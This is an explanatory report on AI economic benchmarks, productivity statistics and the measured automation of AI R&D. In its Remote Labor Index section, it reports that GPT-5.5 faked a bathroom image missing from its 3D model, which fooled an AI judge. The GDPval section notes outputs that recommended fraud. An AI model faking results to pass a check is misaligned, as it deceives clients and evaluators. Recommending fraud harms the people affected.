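Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 74% in February 2026. Experts preferred the model's work in 60% of comparisons, rated the two equal in 14%, and preferred the professional's work in the remaining 26%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT‑5.5 in April. This seems to be the latest top score, since OpenAI's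 *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its next flagship, lists dozens of benchmark results but none for GDPval.

A score of 100% is not a realistic target. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, so even a model as good as the professionals at everything would lose some comparisons. When a second group of experts looked at the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated the model's work as better 23% of the time. They most often rated it "acceptable but subpar", but they called it bad or worse about 29% of the time and catastrophic roughly 3% of the time, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. A win rate counts a catastrophic answer and a slightly dull one equally, as losses.

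The study also shows why cost is hard to settle. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, at about 1/474 of the cost. But someone has to check the work, and redo it if it is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the expected time per task as

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the expert would need to do the task alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expert finished only 1.12 times faster than without AI. A higher win rate helps, but if reviewing still took 109 minutes, even a model that never lost could make the expert at most 3.7 times faster. For AI to match the cost of human labour by a wide margin, people have to be able to trust its work without checking all of it.

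### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, bought past projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, along with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. They kept 240 projects, worth about $144,000 in total. The projects took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. One was to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

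In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The percentage of projects that pass is the automation rate. In 2025 the best system, an agent named Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The evaluators found amateurish work in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete work, such as a truncated video or missing files, in 35.7%. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

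Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest scores, from July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the rise since 2025 may come from a better test set-up. Brand and Burnham say the first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The July models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts until they improved. But the set-up cannot explain the whole rise, because Opus 4.5 already had more time and software and scored only about 4%. The gap between Fable 5 and the other two models is also a little uncertain, since Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and they had $50.

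The evaluators have to be people, which makes the index slow and expensive to update. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times the human score. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that was not in its 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and AI agents are still poor at using such programs.

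### Why the two scores differ so much

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by professionals | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Best score in 2025 study | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Newest top score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
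| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Missing information cannot explain much of the gap, although Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to GDPval giving AI detailed instructions while freelance clients leave much unsaid. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each freelance brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project. The briefs may offer less advice on method, and GDPval's detailed instructions do help. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. Missing information is a better reason to expect AI to do worse in an office than on either benchmark, because office workers often have to find out what the task is before they start.

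Length is a more obvious difference, but the evidence is mixed on whether longer tasks are harder for AI. In GDPval, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that longer projects were no harder for AI than short ones, and perhaps slightly easier. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

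The kind of work probably matters more than the hours. Brand and Burnham note that the index favours projects whose results an evaluator can look at or listen to, so it contains a lot of multimedia work, which models handle less well than text. GDPval is mostly research and writing. But output format alone doesn't determine how well a model does. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of GDPval comparisons when the output was a slide presentation and 14% when it was plain text, though the slides and the plain text came from different occupations.

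Both benchmarks compare AI with a professional, but their rules for success differ. A GDPval expert can prefer a flawed report if the rest of it is better than the human version. A client who ordered five animations and received four would reject the project. If a project has 20 parts that all have to be right, a model that gets each part right 90% of the time would finish only 12% of such projects. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional workflows, seems to show the same effect in newer models. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the workflows but has an average score of 77.4%, presumably because the score gives credit for partly finished work.

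If strict acceptance is part of the reason for the low scores, they could rise quickly. If models' success rate on each part rose from 90% to 99%, the share of finished projects would rise from 12% to 82%. The index would then have shown little progress in the years when models learned to do most of the parts.

### Is AGI already here?

The case that AGI has arrived is strongest under definitions that contain the word "most", such as the one in OpenAI's charter and Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level. FutureSearch's comparison of expert forecasts uses the definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". GDPval covers occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year, and its expert graders usually prefer AI's work to that of a professional with many years' experience. AI does that work in minutes and for very little money. Recent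 models also pass short Turing tests. In OpenAI's Astra announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation credits the model with "effectively reaching human parity" on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

Sceptics can reply that GDPval does not sample most work. It leaves out tasks that need communication with other people, proprietary software or much unwritten knowledge, and most office jobs regularly involve such tasks. Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores would change jobs without replacing the people in them, who would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", but in GDPval a person has already decided what needs doing and written it down.

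The Remote Labor Index also supports the sceptics, because even the best model on it fails more than four out of five real projects. A supporter of the claim could fairly answer that no single person would do well either, since hardly anyone can design a ring, arrange a song and draw a floor plan to a professional standard. Mazeika and colleagues say that they compare AI with the remote economy, which combines the skills of many specialists, rather than with one well-educated person. Compared with the range of a single person, AI may have been ahead for some time.

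Definitions made up of specific tests have this problem too. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition behind Metaculus' forecast of general AI as both too strict and too lenient. The definition requires robotics, so an AI that could do every remote job might fail it. An AI that could do few remote jobs might also pass, because the definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight.

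The answer therefore depends on the definition. AI plausibly meets definitions that require it to do most well-specified tasks, but it does not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's, which requires it to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Automating all intellectual labour is an even stricter standard. In July 2026, the best model on the Remote Labor Index failed at about 200 of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, which refutes the claim that AI can do all intellectual labour, at least for the models tested so far.

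## Can economic statistics detect the automation of intellectual labour?

Economic statistics could reveal the automation of intellectual labour if employers handed most of that labour to AI, but they are too imprecise to detect the small effects that some economists expect. Unlike GDPval and other tests on sampled tasks, they cover most of the economy, and nobody can tune a model to score well on them. Their main weakness is that they record only the work AI actually does. If AI became able to do all intellectual labour, the statistics would not change until employers started using it.

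### How economists calculate productivity

If AI takes over work from people, labour productivity (output divided by hours worked) should rise. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), US output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% that quarter and hours at 0.1%, which gives productivity growth of 3.6%.

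The main US labour productivity series covers about 75% of GDP. It leaves out government, most non-profits and private households because statisticians estimate output there mainly from inputs such as pay (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*). If AI helped a ministry's lawyers handle twice as many cases, the series would not show it.

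Labour productivity also rises when companies buy more equipment, even if nobody uses it any better. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this. It is the efficiency with which an economy turns all its inputs, both labour and capital, into output. Economists estimate its growth as

output growth − s × hours growth − (1 − s) × capital growth

where s is labour's share of income. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 4%, and labour receives 60% of income. Labour productivity grows by 2%, but TFP grows by only 3 − 0.6 − 1.6 = 0.8%, because the extra capital accounts for the rest. The difference matters for AI because companies are spending heavily on data centres, which count as capital.

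### From tasks to the whole economy

AI can make some tasks much cheaper and still have little effect on productivity across the economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates this effect with a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is approximately the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

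Suppose AI cuts the cost of tasks worth 5% of GDP by 30%. Of every $100 the economy spends, those tasks used to cost $5 and now cost $3.50. The $1.50 saved can pay for other things, so productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%. If the change takes five years, it adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

*AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, explains why AI could affect only about 5% of GDP even though it can attempt so much office work. In its example, AI can do tasks that account for 20% of wages, but using it makes financial sense for only half of them. Labour received 53% of US income in the third quarter of 2026, so the affected tasks are worth 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.53 = 5.3% of GDP. Acemoglu's own estimate is lower, and he expects AI to raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

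*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. The formula covers only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply. AI could also speed up research, which would raise growth in every later year, and the essay argues that more use of computing in research could by itself double productivity growth. Acemoglu makes his result conditional on AI working through savings on tasks, so the disagreement is mostly about whether that condition will hold.

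The formula also suggests how large automation would have to be to be noticeable. If AI cut the cost of tasks worth 30% of GDP by 90%, productivity would rise by about 27%, or more than five percentage points a year over five years. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, but even half that effect would be easy to detect.

### Revisions larger than the effect

An extra 0.3 points a year is much harder to detect. Statisticians base the first estimate of a quarter's productivity partly on projections, which they replace as surveys and tax records come in. Later they also change definitions and methods. Glaser and colleagues, who work at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, followed the estimates for 2000 to 2015. Between the first and third estimates, quarterly growth at an annual rate changed by an average of 0.86 points, up or down. Five years later the average change was 1.64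 points. First estimates were also 0.32 points too high on average, an error as large as the AI effect in the example.

Recent revisions have been similar in size. The figures below come from the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and from reports of its other releases in CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, Quartz (2026) and The Tribune.

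| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third of 2026 | 3.6% | not yet available |

According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, the third estimate falls between 1.0 percentage point below and 1.3 percentage points above the first about 80% of the time. The latest figure of 3.6% could easily be revised to 2.6% or 4.9%.

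Quarterly errors partly cancel out over a year, so annual figures change less. The bureau's estimate for 2025 has gone from 2.2% to 2.1% and then 2.3%. But growth itself varies from year to year. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish news report, gives the current figures as 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. That drop is three times as large as the effect in the example.

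Averaging over more years helps, but slowly. Suppose growth in a typical year is about one percentage point above or below its long-run average. The average of n years then has a typical error of 1/√n points. An extra three points of growth would stand out within a year, but an extra 0.3 points would take about 44 years to reach twice the typical error, and many other things would also have changed the trend by then.

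Revisions can change even long-run averages of productivity growth. In March 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked for six quarters in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. A more accurate count of hours can therefore account for much of a change in measured growth that a researcher might otherwise attribute to AI.

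### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

Economists had a similar problem with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies had been investing in information technology for years, yet productivity was growing slowly, a mismatch that became known as the Solow paradox.

One explanation is that a new technology needs other investments before it raises productivity. Companies have to train people, redesign procedures and move decisions to different staff. Suppose a firm's employees work 1,000 hours a year and write 1,000 reports. In the first year with AI, they spend 100 hours learning to use it and write only 900 reports, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The firm has gained valuable know-how, but statisticians do not count know-how as output. Two years later, the same employees write 1,200 reports in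 1,000 hours. Measured productivity growth is now too high, because part of the improvement comes from the earlier investment in know-how, which the statistics left out. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

The opposing view is that small measured gains usually mean small effects. Acemoglu's calculation can explain a weak response without hidden investment, because AI affects only a modest share of tasks and cuts costs modestly on each. Supporters of the J-curve can also explain away any disappointing figure by saying that the gains are still to come. To test the idea, they would have to say in advance when productivity should rise and by how much.

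Both views fit small gains today, but they differ about what happens next. If the J-curve is right, firms should gain more from AI as they learn to use it, even if the technology doesn't improve. Software development is a good place to look for this because programmers adopted AI early and their tools keep detailed records of their work.

### More code than software

A company whose programmers double their activity does not necessarily produce twice as much value. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a public target in June 2025 for engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. Pull requests are bundles of proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers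 and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise could have happened without AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Other methods gave average gains of between 14% and 42% over the whole period, so it is less certain how much AI raised output than that it did.

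The timing fits the J-curve fairly well. Developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI and about twice as much after nine months. But the models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of longer use. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no launch, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers who were already becoming more productive may also have used AI more.

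Programmers do not seem to have met the target by splitting each change into several small ones, which would have required no extra work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures the value of the extra code.

As the amount of code grew, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure can miss defects that take longer to appear. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month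 between July 2025 and April 2026. A productivity calculation that includes all costs would therefore show a smaller gain than the count of pull requests does.

The company was unusually well suited to AI, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was 44% in code collections started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance.

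*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked developers' work closer to the point where it reaches customers. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives its estimates for developers who use autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

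| Measure | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A researcher who counted lines of code would conclude that AI had transformed programming, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Commits, a common measure of coding activity, rose by 180%.

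Demirer and colleagues then looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them, and the data are consistent with both explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where some of the benefit may be.

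The likely reason for the losses along the way is that people still do the later steps. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. As an illustration, let X be the amount of code and H the human work of checking and releasing it, with equal weight on each. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives an output of

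Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X and H both equal 1, Y is 1. From there, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because the same people still have to check and release everything.

Bottlenecks of this kind make productivity a late indicator of automation. Output may grow slowly while AI takes over individual steps, then much faster once AI can also do the steps that were limiting output. The software company's move to AI review may be an early example. Low productivity growth today is therefore compatible with AI doing a large share of the work. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised programmers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

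### What the latest figures can separate

US productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. AI cannot explain all of the improvement, because ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. Growth also has not picked up as AI has improved. It was 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Productivity figures alone cannot show whether growth would have been lower without AI.

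Spending on AI also makes the figures harder to interpret. Building a data centre adds to output before its AI has done any work. In January 2026 ColoradoBiz reported that economists thought AI investment was boosting output while companies were hiring less. If so, labour productivity would rise whether or not the AI turned out to be useful.

Labour's share of income is another possible sign, since automation would move income from workers to the owners of AI. In the third quarter of 2026, the share was 53%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so a decline is weak evidence of automation on its own.

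The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms directly whether they use AI, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so part of any increase from earlier figures could come from the new wording. If the wording stays the same, the survey can show that AI is spreading, but it reveals little about how much work AI does, because it counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated a department.

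In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the view that companies are adopting AI faster than they are benefiting from it, but the survey answers depend on managers' judgement of what profits would have been without AI. Profit can also understate the benefit. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition forces them to lower prices, customers gain and profits stay the same.

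Employment data might reveal automation earlier, because a company can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses experienced staff. An August 2026 update to "Canaries", a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind that of their peers. The update found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

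The gap is much larger than the productivity effects above, but its cause is less certain. Many jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. Employers may have become reluctant to hire beginners for these jobs because training them remotely is difficult, which would produce a similar gap without any automation. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily people can do them remotely. If the gap for young workers also appeared in exposed jobs that have to be done on site, and widened as AI improved, remote work would be a much less convincing explanation.

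## How much of AI R&D is already automated?

AI companies can log what their AI does each day, so their records can show the automation of AI R&D sooner than economic statistics can show the automation of other work. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures from such records. Anthropic reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of its AI R&D in August 2026, but that none of it was fully autonomous. OpenAI reported that in October its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. These figures describe how much AI does while people are there, but not how research would go without people, which is what full automation depends on.

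### Removing the researchers

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines AI R&D as fully automated if the leading AI company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% if it fired its entire technical staff. Cotra admits that the 25% threshold is fairly arbitrary, and a stricter or looser one would change the date of full automation.

Her test measures whether AI can work alone, not how useful it is. Harvests would collapse without farm machines, but they would also fall to nothing without farmers, because the machines can't run a farm by themselves. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

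Cotra also names three thresholds: adequacy, parity and supremacy. In the table, a company with both people and AI progresses at a pace of 100. Its AI alone would progress at a pace of A, and its people alone at a pace of P.

| Threshold | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 | AI alone makes some progress, however slow |
| Parity | A > P | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people |
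| Full automation | A > 75 | Losing the people would cost less than a quarter of the pace |
| Supremacy | A > 100 | Progress would be faster without the people |

Parity can come long before full automation. If A is 20 and P is 10, the AI matters more than the staff, but firing the staff would cut progress by 80%. Supremacy already exists in chess, where a person helping a computer can only slow it down.

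When she wrote, Cotra thought that AI had not reached adequacy and that agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. But she would not have been very surprised to learn that it had, because the moment would be easy to miss. No company would hand its research to AI that can barely do it, so the first AI able to keep research going alone would still be working under people. A company could test for adequacy by giving agents some computing power, forbidding anyone to help them, and checking months later whether they had improved a model. The test would have to last long enough for the work people had set up beforehand to run out.

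Cotra's best guess was that adequacy would arrive within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. If she is right, it will be hard to date the arrival of adequacy.

Companies and forecasters have named other milestones, most of which leave people with something to do.

| Milestone | Used by | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | OpenAI | Define and direct the research |
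| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | Everything except coding |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Supervise |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Nothing essential |
| Full automation | Cotra | Work worth less than a quarter of the pace |

Lifland and Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its automated coder could replace a leading company's whole coding staff, but someone would still have to choose the experiments. By contrast, OpenAI's automated AI researcher, which the company hopes to have by March 2028, could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, according to Fortune (2026).

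OpenAI says it has already reached its goal of building an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so it is hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and tasks of several days are presumably harder. The claim may still be true, because an intern is allowed to ask for help.

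### Counting tasks instead of code

AI's share of new code is the easiest measure of automation to collect, and it is already high. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites 50% of new code at Google.

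In August, three months after Claude's share of the code had passed 80%, Anthropic counted only 26% of its AI R&D as led by Claude. These figures are compatible because Claude can write nearly all the code while a researcher decides what it should do, checks it and fits the pieces together. As Claude wrote more, human code review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude's share of the code doesn't measure this human work, or research that involves little code.

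Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and their tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for measuring the automation of AI R&D. For example, one task of a computer research scientist is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to cover all the work of a leading AI company with more than sixty narrower tasks. It groups them into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. The fourth phase, for example, includes watching training runs, catching problems as they emerge and recovering runs that falter.

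Epoch's researchers then rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves |
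| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

When a benchmark score rises, readers can use a list like this to see which tasks the benchmark covers and which it leaves out. Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective, though, and the list describes how people do research today. AI may never need to automate some of these tasks, such as writing a memo for colleagues, if it can share results with other AI in another way. It might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case the list would miss the most important work.

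The list also doesn't weight the tasks by importance. AI could score a 5 on fifty tasks and still depend on people for the ten that determine whether a new model is good.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic used Epoch's scale to measure its own work in a prototype R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's own models rate the work from 0 to 5 using internal records, including Slack chat messages, and the company adds up how much falls at each level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 or above, so AI collaborated under close direction on at least a further 64%. Anthropic found nothing at level 5, where an AI would notice a problem, devise a solution, then build, test and deploy it without a person.

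The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how quickly AI improved. The index counts work that AI "leads", but not work on which it "collaborates". If AI was already close to leading much of the work in February, a moderate improvement could have moved a quarter of all the work into the "leads" category. The figure could also stall later, even if AI keeps improving, if little of the remaining work is close to that threshold.

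The difference between close direction and general supervision also depends partly on how much a researcher trusts the model. A team that stops reading every draft has moved from 3 to 4, even if the AI hasn't changed and the team's trust in it isn't justified.

The percentage also depends on how the index weights the work. Suppose each task counts once, and in February Claude leads one task in 100. Over the next six months, staff give it 34 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as drawing more charts of each experiment. Claude now leads 35 tasks out of 134, or 26%, although it has taken over none of the work people used to do. Weighting each task by the time a skilled person would need doesn't solve this, because the extra charts would have taken people time too. To measure how much human work Claude has replaced, an index needs a fixed list of tasks from before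 the change, or a way to weight tasks by how much the research depends on them.

Using AI to rate the work is a separate problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI, and the lack of a standard method. A model might overrate AI's part because the records describe an agent's actions in detail but leave out conversations people had in person. Human raters could check for this by scoring a sample of the same records, but they would also need to interview the people involved, since those conversations aren't in Slack either.

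### What 26% means if the rest is a bottleneck

A simple calculation called Amdahl's law shows how little a 26% share may speed up research. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is 0.26, doing that share of the work instantly would make the whole process only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before.

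That is too pessimistic for Anthropic, because AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead. Suppose people need half as much time for the 64% of the work where they collaborate with Claude, a tenth as much for the 26% that Claude leads, and the same amount for the remaining 10%. The total falls to 0.32 + 0.026 + 0.10, or about 45% of the original, so the same staff could do 2.2 times as much. Both answers use the same 26%, and they differ because of the 64%, where the size of the saving is a guess. Both calculations also assume that the shares refer to the time the work would take without AI, and they cover only staff time, although the pace of AI progress also depends on computing power.

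Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses similar reasoning about code. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, then even instant coding can at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In practice, researchers can skip some of the other work or do it less carefully, so their output could more than double, but the extra code may be less valuable.

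The index is even less informative about Cotra's test, because it records how Anthropic divides the work, not whether the AI needs the human help it gets. At level 4, a person still supervises the AI, corrects its course and approves the result. If the AI needs that help, firing the staff would stop all the work, even if Claude led 99% of it instead of 26%. But some of the supervision may be a precaution, in which case AI could already do more alone than the index suggests.

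### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's figures come closer to testing whether agents can work alone, because they measure how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers actually give them. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, in October agents finished on their own 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

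An AI classifier produced the September report's version of these figures by estimating how long a person would have needed to do the work in agents' sessions and judging whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. Excluding them probably favours tasks with a clear result, such as fixing a bug, over tasks such as deciding whether a surprising result is worth pursuing.

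The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report and a Russian news article about it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Finished by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
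| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Averages for whole phases are less extreme. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

A research project usually involves several of these tasks. Suppose an agent gets one attempt each at building an environment, launching a training run in it and monitoring the run. If the chances of success are independent, it will complete all three 0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79, or about 8%, of the time. Agents can often try again, so the true figure may be higher, but the tasks they are worst at still limit how far they get by themselves.

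According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions may have been only encouragement and others may have kept the task from failing, but the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026) that agents' reliability on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat in early 2026. OpenAI, however, said that success rates had generally increased between January and July. In the newer figures, success rates doubled for shorter tasks and more than doubled for longer ones, which suggests that reliability was not flat over the year as a whole.

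Naam could still be right about the early months, because most of the improvement may have come after July. The two reports also seem to use different measures, since the September figures include successes that needed a person's help and the November figures cover tasks that agents finished alone. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of tasks in both March and October, with or without help, but the share of those successes that need help falls from 60% to 25%. Reliability by the September measure stays at 60%, while the share of all tasks that agents finish alone rises from 24% to 45%.

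OpenAI warns that the rise may also reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. They could have learned what agents are good at and stopped asking for the rest. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because even on code for serving models, one of the agents' weakest areas, they recently succeeded 25% of the time, slightly above the March average for all two-to-four-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, since the 25% may include tasks of other lengths. To rule out this explanation, OpenAI could give old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

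OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. By October, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures show that researchers want the help, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 times as much running time need not produce 3.1 times as much research. An agent that spends all night on a failed approach still adds more than a workday to the total.

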